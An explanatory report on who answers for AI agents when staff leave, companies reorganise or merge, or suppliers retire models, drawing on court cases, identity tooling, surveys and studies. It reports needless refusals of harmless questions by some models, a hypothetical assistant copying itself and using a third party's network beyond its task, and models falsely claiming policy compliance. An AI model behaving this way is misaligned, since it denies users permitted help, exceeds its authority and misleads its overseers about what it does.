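# Keeping accountability for AI agents through mergers, reorganisations and changes of supplier

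## What it means to answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents for tasks such as answering customers, paying invoices and writing code. Answering for an agent means explaining what it did, correcting it, and paying for any harm. Working out who must do this gets harder when people leave, departments merge, or the business changes suppliers or owners, because the software can keep running throughout. An orphaned agent is one that still runs, or still has access to other systems, although nobody is currently responsible for it.

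Suppose a retailer sells furniture online. Three people in its customer service department build an agent to handle refunds, using a model the retailer rents. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and either sends the money back or refuses. Nobody checks individual cases. The policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but one line of the agent's instructions counts the 30 days from dispatch, so a customer whose sofa arrives late can be wrongly refused a refund. In March the agent wrongly refuses one such customer a $400 refund. In June the retailer sells its online shop, and the buyer keeps the agent running. In September the agent wrongly refuses a second customer a $400 refund because of the same line.

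Both customers complain in October. By then the team's leader has left, the two engineers work on something else, and the buyer's staff know the agent only as an entry on a cloud bill. The March customer and the September customer may need to pursue different companies, and perhaps nobody at either company knows how to switch the agent off. Much depends on how the parties arranged the sale.

### The parts of an agent and who holds them

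The refund agent has six parts, and even before the sale they sit with several companies.

| Part | What it is | Who holds it before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI system that turns text into decisions | An AI company, which charges by use |
| Instructions | The text that sets the agent's job, its policy and its limits | The customer service team |
| Memory | Stored notes and past cases that the agent draws on | A database company, in the retailer's account |
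| Tools | The connections through which the agent acts | A helpdesk software firm and a payment processor |
| Credentials | The passwords and digital keys that open those connections | The retailer; the team leader's own login, reused |
| Logs | The record of what the agent received and did | A cloud host, which deletes them after 90 days |

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, here the AI company. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and uses it under its own authority, here the retailer until June and the buyer afterwards. Real supply chains can involve more parties. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* (Chang, 2026), a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, lists the builder of the model, the builder of the tools around it, the platform, the cloud host, the business that deploys the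 agent and the end user. Each controls only part of the system.

The term "the agent" is also ambiguous. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent (a model plus its instructions, tools and credentials), the running copy, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration can run as thousands of copies at once, and somebody can change an agent's instructions or steal its credentials without touching the model. A buyer who acquires "the refund agent" might therefore receive the instructions but no right to use the model, or a running copy whose credentials still belong to somebody else.

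Most organisations apparently don't give AI agents their own identities. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% do, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys and the rest let them use credentials that belong to human staff. In the refund example, the payment processor's records would list every refund under the team leader's login, including those the agent paid out after the team leader had left the company.

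### Four things that can go missing separately

Four things have to be in place before anybody can properly answer for an agent.

A legal person must have the duty to answer for what an AI agent does. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The one that answers for the agent is its accountable entity, usually a company. Inside the accountable entity, a named person, the responsible officer, must have both the power and the duty to supervise the agent and shut it down. Explaining the agent's acts requires its logs and a record of which versions of the instructions and the model were in use on the day. Money must also be available, from the company's own accounts or from an insurer, to compensate people whom the agent harms.

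A company can lose any one of these and keep the others. In the refund example, the buyer in October exists, has money and holds September's logs, but no one on its staff knows where the instructions are, so the faulty line stays in. The retailer may be able and willing to pay, but it can no longer reconstruct why the agent refused because the cloud host deleted the March logs in June. A company could also have complete logs and a knowledgeable engineer but no money.

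This section keeps the four apart because they are preserved in different ways. A clause in a sale contract can make a buyer take on a debt, but someone still has to tell the buyer's engineers which password the agent uses.

### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

An AI agent has no legal personhood. It owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over, and it cannot be fined or imprisoned. Courts look instead for a person or company behind the software, as the two most often cited decisions show. Both decisions concern systems simpler than a full agent, so they are evidence about agents only by analogy.

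In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after the death of a grandmother. According to the chatbot, a traveller could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but another page of the website ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but did not get the reduced fare. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He found negligent misrepresentation (a careless, misleading statement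 that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it) and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's own summary of what the airline's argument about its chatbot implied, although commentators, including Chang, often attribute it to the airline. The decision also carries limited weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court.

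Moffatt is useful here because it was an easy case. The airline existed and could pay. One of its employees had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and had noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. But the crucial record was a screenshot the customer had kept. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. A customer without a screenshot, complaining to a company that had since bought the website, would have been in a much weaker position.

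*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software supplied by one company and used by others. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's applicant-screening software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but not the employers. US discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent of" an employer, using "agent" in its older legal sense of somebody who acts on another's behalf. In a 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed over to it the traditional employer's job of rejecting applicants. The alleged agent was Workday the company, and nobody proposed to hold its software liable.

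Lin reasoned that exempting vendors would leave a gap in liability. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects every graduate of historically black colleges, and the employers who use it do not know this. The employers lack the intent that a claim of intentional discrimination requires, so if the vendor cannot be sued either, no one is liable. Lin also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a function to software from delegating it to a person, and thought that such a distinction could gut the law. Lin would not, however, treat the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants as the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

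All this came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, and no court has yet found Workday liable. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a nationwide group action. Cheng-chi Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) puts the number of applications that Workday processed in the relevant period at about 1.1 billion. In June 2026 Lin refused most of Workday's request to throw out newer claims (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026), and in July she turned down its request for an early appeal (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

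Workday bought a firm called HiredScore in 2024, a year after Mobley sued, and argued that applicants screened by HiredScore's tools did not belong in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that Lin disagreed. HR Dive noted that Workday had also described HiredScore as a separate product on a separate technology platform, but Lin still told Workday to identify the customers who had switched the tools on. The ruling was about who may join the suit and did not decide whether a buyer is liable for what the acquired firm did before the purchase.

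In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group action, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs want. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, which the court has not yet ruled on. Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. So more than three years in, part of the dispute is about records of which tool handled each person and whose configuration it used.

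The law of agency requires control, and one objection to Lin's approach is that an employer hardly controls a vendor whose secret formula it cannot inspect. Cheng-chi Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. Employers can end the contract, turn a feature off, audit the results or overrule a rejection. That seems right as law, but it offers little reassurance in practice, because an employer keeps the right even after losing the staff who knew how to use it.

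Some legislators have acted without waiting for the courts. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 an employer in Connecticut can no longer defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. Rules like this remove one defence, but they presuppose that the employer still exists.

### Tying each act to a principal

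Before a court can decide whether a company is liable, someone has to work out which company's agent took the action. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the routing.

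The story lacks what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a tie between every action of an AI and some human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. They compare it to the Know Your Customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people to catch fraud and money laundering. The tie does not settle liability, but it supplies a name to start from and prevents one person from taking the blame for another's agent.

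They do not think thin identity is enough. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and sometimes pursue aims that no human chose, so they think the law should also be able to penalise agents directly. That requires "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart as lasting actors with goals of their own. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, to provide it. One can accept the case for thin identity while doubting the case for thick identity, and thin identity meets most of the need when a business changes hands.

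The tie between an agent and whoever answers for it does need adapting. People change jobs, so the tie should lead to a legal entity, with the responsible officer named alongside and the name updated whenever it changes. The tie also needs a date. In the refund example, the retailer answers for the agent in March and the buyer in September, but the payment processor's records name a former employee for both months. Even an accurate name doesn't give anyone the power to stop the agent or the money to pay.

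### The events that break the tie

Eight kinds of event can break the link between an agent and whoever answers for it. We inferred the typical effect of each from how the event works, not from a count of agents that went wrong.

- When an employee departs, the company still owes the duty and still has its money, but the power to stop the agent may leave too, if only that employee knew how it worked or held the password.
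- A reorganisation leaves the company legally unchanged. It tends to break the link to the responsible officer, because each new department can believe that the agent belongs to another.
- A change of supplier mostly endangers the records, which often sit in the old supplier's systems and disappear with the account.
- In a share sale the buyer purchases the company itself, which keeps its contracts and debts. The duty survives, and the likelier loss is the officer with the power to stop the agent, once the new owner replaces the managers.
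- In a statutory merger two companies combine and the surviving one takes over all rights and debts by law. Here the records are most at risk, as two sets of computer systems become one.
- An asset sale, the purchase of chosen property from a company, normally without its debts, separates the duty from the power. The retailer would still owe the March customer while the buyer controlled the agent. Successor liability, the set of rules under which a buyer of assets must nevertheless answer for the seller's wrongs, is the exception.
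- Bankruptcy takes the money. A court may also approve a free and clear sale, which strips earlier claims from the property sold, so that customers cannot follow the agent to its new owner.
- Dissolution ends the company's legal existence, and with it the legal person that owed the duty. If the retailer dissolves itself after selling the shop, the March customer may have a good claim and nobody to bring it against.

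## Staff changes and reorganisations

Resignations and reorganisations don't change which entity is accountable for an agent, but they can leave the agent without a responsible officer or anyone who knows how it works.

### How an agent becomes orphaned inside one company

Suppose the leader of the retailer's customer service team resigns in May, a month before the sale of the online shop. In five steps, each of which looks harmless at the time, the refund agent ends up with no one accountable for it.

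1. In January the team leader builds the agent with two engineers and connects it to the payment processor with a personal login. A separate account would have meant a request to the IT department and a wait.
2. The company's list of software has an owner field, and the team leader enters the name of the team.
3. In May the team leader leaves and the company dissolves the team. The engineers move to other departments. Nobody edits the owner field, which now names a team without members.
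4. The IT department closes the team leader's account in the company's own directory. The login at the payment processor sits in another company's system and stays open.
5. The cloud host goes on starting the agent whenever a customer writes in. The login still works, so the agent goes on paying and refusing refunds.

The team leader's name in the owner field would have gone out of date just as quickly. Sometimes a colleague takes over a leaver's account to keep things running, and the agent acts under the identity of somebody who may not know the agent exists.

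Whether an agent keeps running after its owner's account is closed depends on its credentials. Software often uses tokens, which a system issues after a login so that the software can return without the password. A delegated token lets software act on behalf of one person, and closing that person's account can cut it off. Microsoft's *How to manage orphan flows when the owner leaves the organization*, which covers an older tool for automating office tasks, says that an automated task may start failing once its owner's identity is no longer valid. Such a failure is inconvenient, but it prompts someone to investigate. An agent that uses a shared key or has its own identity keeps running, so no failure draws attention to it.

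Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that in a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their agents use shared service accounts and 31% said they let agents run under a human user's identity.

Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* repeats the usual security advice to give every agent unique credentials. This improves the records, since the payment processor would stop listing refunds under a former employee. But an agent with its own credentials also keeps running when the employee's are revoked, so the company needs some other way to notice that the person responsible for the agent has left.

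### Why leaver procedures miss agents

In a leaver procedure, the human resources department (HR) records a person's last working day, and IT then looks for whatever belongs to that person. Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* lists steps a company can automate, such as disabling the account, taking back licences, removing the person from groups and cancelling the tokens that keep them logged in. These steps act on the leaver's own account, but an agent with its own identity has a separate account, and a key pasted into an agent's settings may not appear in any directory.

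To find agents whose owners have left, somebody has to start with each agent and check the people it depends on. *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, an unofficial guide for financial firms by judeper, recommends a quarterly check for firms that cannot use Microsoft's automated ones. They should compare their register of agents with HR's list of people who left in the previous 90 days and with the list of disabled accounts. This check works only for agents on the register.

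Owners who change jobs within the company are harder to detect than those who leave. Their accounts stay active and the directory still lists a valid owner, although they may have lost the access, time or knowledge to look after the agent. The ten warning signs in judeper's guide include disabled accounts, expired licences and long inactivity, but none would identify an owner who has moved to another department. Microsoft treats an agent as orphaned when its owner changes roles, but detecting this requires HR data about moves as well as departures.

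### What Microsoft's products do

Microsoft Entra, the company's directory of user accounts, has fields for recording the people responsible for AI agents. Its Entra Agent ID component gives each agent an identity and can link that identity to people in three roles, which Microsoft defines as follows.

| Role | Required? | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes, when somebody creates the agent's identity | Decides whether the agent is still needed; can disable it, delete it recoverably and change its sponsors |
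| Owner | No | Changes settings and credentials; can also switch a disabled agent back on |
| Manager | No | Can request access for the agent's user account; cannot change or delete the agent |

The sponsor comes closest to a responsible officer, but can stop an agent and cannot repair it. The refund agent's sponsor, for example, could switch it off but could not replace the team leader's login. A sponsor also cannot undo a mistaken shutdown. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that an owner or administrator has to re-enable the agent. If the optional owner field is empty, only an administrator can do so, which is a reason to hesitate before switching the agent off.

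If nobody chooses a sponsor, the role normally falls to whoever created the agent. Simform, a software consultancy, points out that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, creates an agent's identity before anybody has reviewed or published it. The accountable person is therefore often the agent's creator, whatever their seniority.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization* says Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. The task list instead describes a transfer task that replaces the leaver with their manager as sponsor of every agent the leaver sponsors. This task works only if the leaver's record names a manager, and Microsoft tells administrators to add the task to a workflow themselves.

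Simform concludes that the transfer happens only where somebody has built that workflow. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and leaves in September. Her department head had left in June, so her manager field is blank, and the agent keeps running with a former employee as its sponsor. Two departures so close together would not be unusual in a reorganisation.

Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that if the role passes automatically to the manager without notification workflows, "no human actively knows they are now responsible". Whether or not the transfer is automatic, the directory still contains a name, so a check for empty fields won't detect the problem.

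Copilot Studio has separate tools for agents that have already lost their owner. An administrator can assign a new owner, who can then edit the agent, while the old owner loses access. Microsoft says a new owner with the right permission can read all the agent's existing transcripts, so part of the record remains available after the handover. The new owner must belong to the same tenant (the organisation's Microsoft environment), so an administrator cannot use these tools to transfer an agent to a buyer's staff who work in a different tenant.

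Microsoft has extended these tools in stages. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* announced a dashboard card for finding agents without a valid owner. At first, administrators could only block or delete these agents. They can now also reassign them in bulk to the previous owners' managers. According to Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*, an administrator has to start this process by hand, but automation is planned. The version that Pentyala (2026) demonstrated in July covers only agents from Agent Builder, a simpler Microsoft tool.

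In Microsoft's dashboard, "ownerless" means that an agent has no assigned owner, which is only one of the ten warning signs in judeper's guide. Microsoft explains that blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, so an administrator could block the agent and leave it working elsewhere.

Microsoft is also testing a rule for unused agents. As EntraDiff describes it, Entra notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. That should remove abandoned experiments, but it would not affect the refund agent, which runs every day.

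### How many agents have no owner

The available figures come mostly from surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran with funding from companies that sell agent security. Token Security paid for one (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and helped write the questions. Zenity, another vendor, commissioned *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which had a sample of 445, according to Claw Times.

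| Survey | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, online, January 2026 | 21% have a formal process for retiring agents; 82% discovered previously unknown agents in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 15% say that 76–100% of their agents have a defined owner; the most common answer, from 34%, is 26–50% |

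The survey sponsors profit from alarming answers. Respondents may also be unable to see what they are asked to estimate, so a security manager can only guess how many unlisted agents lack an owner.

The Alliance's headline on the Token Security survey, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, overstates the result. Respondents reported discovering agents they had not known about. A company that searches hard will find more of them, so some of the 82% may have better control than companies that found none. The figure on retiring agents is more useful, because respondents can know whether their company has a formal process for it.

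The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* reports that 85% of IT staff in an Ivanti survey believed every agent has a named owner, but only 42% of respondents said ownership was clear. The 85% figure is hard to reconcile with Zenity's 15%, although the questions and samples differ. The Ivanti figures are second-hand, but they suggest that an agent can have a named owner even when people are unsure who is responsible for it.

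Consultants have found similar weaknesses, though they sell advice on the subject. Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* reports that only 10% of chief information officers could supply core governance information on request for every working agent.

None of these figures measures how often agents lose their owners through departures or reorganisations, but they do make it plausible that many companies would fail to notice.

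### Evidence from older software

Researchers have studied staff departures and organisational structure more carefully for conventional software than for AI agents. Their work concerns faults and abandoned projects, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether the structure of the teams that built Windows Vista could predict which parts of it would fail after release. They calculated eight measures for each of 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system. These included how many engineers had changed the file, how many of those engineers had since left Microsoft, and how high in the hierarchy one had to go to find a single manager over most of the work. They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different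 random splits.

Knowing who had worked on a file, and their position in the company, predicted failures better than studying the file itself. About 86% of the files flagged by the model that used this information were failure-prone, and it caught 84% of all the failure-prone files. For a model based on how much the code had changed, the corresponding figures were about 79% and 80%. A model based on the code's complexity caught only 66% of the failure-prone files.

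The study covers one product at one company and does not show that organisational structure caused the faults. Difficult parts of Vista may have both needed more engineers and had more bugs. The model also combines all eight measures, so it cannot show how much the departures contributed on their own.

Avelino, Constantinou, Valente and colleagues (2019) studied developer departures in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and identified in each the small group of developers whose loss would leave more than half the files without a main author. The whole group had stopped contributing in 315 projects (16%). New developers rescued 128 of these (about 41%), and the rest had found no replacement.

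They also surveyed people who had stepped in and found that the main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the project's code. An engineer who inherits an agent without its passwords would face a similar access problem.

Companies might do better than 41%, because they can order an employee to take over, whereas open-source projects depend heavily on volunteers. But anyone can see that a public project has become inactive, while an orphaned agent may seem fine from outside because it is still doing its job.

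### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of a software function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The software did not use AI, but it placed orders without a person approving each one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

The program received large orders and filled each one by sending smaller orders to the stock market. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

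In July 2012 Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

On August 1 the eighth server received orders with the marker and started Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of stock positions it had never meant to take.

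Anyone with authority over the program could have prevented this by deleting Power Peg between 2003 and 2012. On the day itself, a group of employees could also have prevented it or cut it short. Between about 8 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

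Once trading began, the engineers tried to find the fault while the program was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that would block further orders.

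The SEC fined Knight $12 million and blamed missing controls. It did not trace the failure to staff departures, so the case offers little evidence of how code comes to be neglected, though it is good evidence of how dangerous neglected code can be. Knight had money, engineers and a legal duty to control its trading, yet nobody was responsible for removing Power Peg or had clear instructions to shut the system down.

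### Naming one person for each agent

The standard advice is to name one human owner for every agent. Dux Raymond Sy, an executive at the software vendor AvePoint, says in SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026) that the owner should be the person the company calls at 2 a.m., never a team or a shared inbox. He would add a reviewer who samples the agent's work, an approver for risky actions and somebody with authority to shut the agent down.

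At Knight Capital, nobody acted on 97 emails sent to a group of staff. A named owner with a duty to read them might have acted before the market opened at 9:30. An owner can also receive customers' complaints and tell IT whether an agent is still needed.

But naming someone as accountable for an agent does not give them power over it. If the person called when the agent goes wrong cannot switch it off, the company has mainly decided whom to blame. In a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM (2026), two-thirds said that their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. IBM sells such systems and services, but the complaint is plausible.

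The name also goes out of date. Suppose the retailer had named one of the two engineers as owner of the refund agent. In May the reorganisation moves her to the warehouse department. She is still an employee with an active account, so an automatic check finds a valid owner, but her new job gives her no access to the customer service tools and no time for refunds. If the company transferred the agent to her manager after HR had updated its records, the agent would go to the head of the warehouse.

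A group can outlast any one employee. Microsoft allows groups as sponsors, though not as owners, and a rule based on HR data can fill the group automatically. The rule handles an ordinary resignation well, because the replacement joins the group when HR enters the new job. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns of a delay of up to 24 hours after membership changes. A reorganisation can change the data the rule relies on. If the rule selects everyone in "Customer Service" and HR renames the department "Customer Experience", the group will be empty. Even when the group has members, each may assume that another is watching the agent.

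A more reliable arrangement is to assign responsibility for an agent to a post that the company has to keep filled, such as head of customer service, and to record the current holder by name. A handover should count only once the new holder has accepted it and shown that they can stop the agent. British banks already have to arrange handovers for their senior managers. Before closing a post or dissolving a department, the company would have to assign responsibility for each affected agent to another post or switch the agent off.

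A full handover for every agent would take a great deal of time. Simform reports that Microsoft's agent register held nearly 40 million agents two months after its launch, and many of them probably do little more than draft text. A company could reasonably reserve the full handover for agents that can spend money, change records or deal with customers, and let the rest lapse when their makers leave.

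## Changes of supplier

A change of supplier leaves the accountable entity in place. The furniture retailer still owes its customers a correct refund decision, whichever AI company's model makes it. But the retailer can lose the outside parts its agent runs on, along with the records it needs to explain what the agent did.

### What a deployer loses when a contract ends

A deployer that rents a model usually has no copy of it. When the contract ends, the agent stops working, and nobody can rerun an old case on the model to see why the agent refused a refund, for example. If the agent runs on a supplier's platform, the deployer can also lose its instructions, tool settings, memory and logs. The supplier's engineers may be the only people who know the reasons for the agent's settings.

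The deployer may also lose an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, though some deployers never had one. In *Expert guide*, a law firm's advice on buying AI companies, Teys and Kipriotis (2026) warn that terms of use may require the user to indemnify the provider when the system's output infringes somebody's rights. They add that if a rented tool malfunctions, the company that built on it may breach its promises to its own customers.

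How much of this a deployer can save depends mostly on how much warning it gets.

### Retired models and interfaces

OpenAI closed its Assistants API on August 26, 2026. The API (an interface through which one program uses another) kept much of an agent on OpenAI's servers. An "assistant" held the choice of model, the instructions and the tools, and a "thread" held the messages of one conversation. A company could build something like the refund agent with little code, but it then had few of the agent's parts on its own systems.

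Developers had a year's notice before OpenAI closed the Assistants API. A forum thread, *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, quotes OpenAI's earlier promise of a migration guide that would let developers preserve all their data. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* contains code for copying conversation threads, but the request that fetches the messages stopped working when the API closed. The guide now tells developers to use whatever messages their own applications have stored. Developers who didn't copy their threads before the closure can no longer retrieve them.

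Some users did not understand what was closing. In the forum thread *Assistants API beta deprecation*, a developer whose clients used assistants through OpenAI's dashboard had seen no banner there and asked whether the assistants would disappear too. In *Deprecation Notice*, a customer of the business software company Zoho posted OpenAI's email and asked what users of Zoho's connection to OpenAI should do. The warning goes by email to the customer on record, so if the refund agent's account were in the name of the team leader who left in May, nobody would read it.

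The suggested replacement did not last either. The guide advises developers to turn each assistant into a "prompt", a stored object with the same kind of configuration. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of closures, the company announced on June 3, 2026, twelve weeks before the Assistants API closed, that it would shut down these prompts on November 30. It set the same date for Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, and Evals, a platform for testing them. A developer who followed the guide in August would have had to move the instructions again within about three months. OpenAI now recommends keeping instructions in the developer's own code, which also makes it easier to show later what the agent was told to do.

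OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. It can retire previews with about two weeks' notice, and a safety or compliance problem can shorten any of these periods. The first version of GPT-5, dated August 2025, is due to be retired on December 11, 2026, sixteen months later. In some cases a customer can keep using a model after its retirement date by paying for dedicated capacity.

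Deployers routinely have to replace an agent's model because the supplier retires it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the retirement cycle at roughly twelve months and notes that each retirement affects every product built on the model. At that rate, an agent that runs for five years would change models about four times, even if the deployer never wanted it to.

Developers mostly respond by changing the model's name in the code. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 such changes in open-source applications, using programmers' edits and the messages they wrote to describe them. A set of tests was mentioned in 4.5% of the messages, and 11% of the edits added a line that checks or evaluates the output. Only 8% altered the instructions given to the model. Companies with paying customers may test more carefully, and some tests would leave no trace in these records. Even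 so, many applications apparently change models without any check that would reveal a new mistake.

The same study found that few applications leave their provider. Of the 2,236 changes that named a destination, 8% replaced the provider and another 16% added a second one. Developers who reported that the retirement broke something were no more likely to leave than the others.

### A new model under the old name

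Suppose the AI company retires the model behind the refund agent, and an engineer changes one line of settings to point to its successor. The agent keeps its name, instructions, memory and login at the payment processor, and the retailer's list of software stays the same. But a different system now makes the decisions, so the retailer in effect has a new agent, and any testing or approval applied to the old one. A company that alters an AI system sometimes also takes on the provider's legal duties, but the practical problem exists either way.

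Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent stays the same when only its model changes. They gave identical personas, memories and rules to three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and ran 5,760 compliance tests across twelve regulated fields. Only some replacements changed the agent's decisions significantly. The same material made one model considerably more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two, changing which model complied best.

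Every model in the study claimed to comply fully with the policy, including those that broke it under pressure. An engineer will therefore learn very little by asking the new refund agent whether it follows the 30-day rule. The engineer has to give it cases and check its decisions.

A better model can still be worse at particular tasks. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different days, the study estimated how often each version got each test item right, and counted only changes too large to be chance. In all nine comparisons, the new version had reliably improved on some items and reliably worsened on others, even where the overall score did not show this. On a test of following instructions, the latest replacement lost 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring and almost nothing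 under looser scoring. The strict result matters more for an agent whose payment tool accepts requests only in an exact format.

The old model can also influence the new one through the agent's history. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) had one model take over tasks with the record that another had left. In web shopping and travel planning, the new model's reasoning became more like the old one's. When a larger model inherited a smaller one's history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The shifts were weaker in web search, and the study does not establish that they caused the accompanying changes in performance. But they suggest that testing a new model on its own, with an empty memory, can wrongly predict how it will behave in an existing agent.

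*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating a model upgrade as a migration of the agent's memory too. The deployer should test the new model on the old notes and keep a protected copy of the original history where its policies allow. It should also rebuild the whole vector index, the numerical catalogue that lets an agent find notes by meaning. If the new agent forgets something, engineers need to work out whether it failed to write the note, find it or read it correctly, because each fault needs a different repair.

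### Rules kept outside the model

If models differ so much, a deployer might do better to put its most important rules in ordinary software around the model, where they won't change when the model does. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia tested a version of this idea on refusals, which vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) found models that refused 0.6% of the time and one that refused 94.9% of the time on identical biology prompts.

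In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) put 146 questions to ten models from five vendors. The questions were like those South Australian public bodies might receive, on subjects such as court procedure, housing and mental-health crises. According to the answer key, the models should refuse 16 of them.

The researchers' "harness", about 3,000 lines of code, had three parts. The first read the labels on each question, such as its subject and level of risk, and added matching requirements to the model's instructions. The second restricted the model to a register of 951 government sources. The third required the model to answer in a fixed form, with fields for whether it was refusing and whether a person should review the case. A program checked that the form was complete, but the model still decided whether to refuse.

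| Set-up | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Range in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a general instruction | 1.4% | 97.3% | 95.9 |
| Model with basic document search | 2.1% | 39.7% | 37.7 |
| Model with stronger document search | 2.1% | 37.0% | 34.9 |
| Model inside the harness | 6.8% | 28.8% | 21.9 |

The 97.3% figure was for Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 93% of the harmless, low-risk questions without the harness and none with it. The harness also improved all ten models' scores on a measure that counts both missed and needless refusals. With Claude Opus 4.7 excluded from the comparison, the harness still narrowed the range by a factor of 2.7, compared with 4.4 for all ten models.

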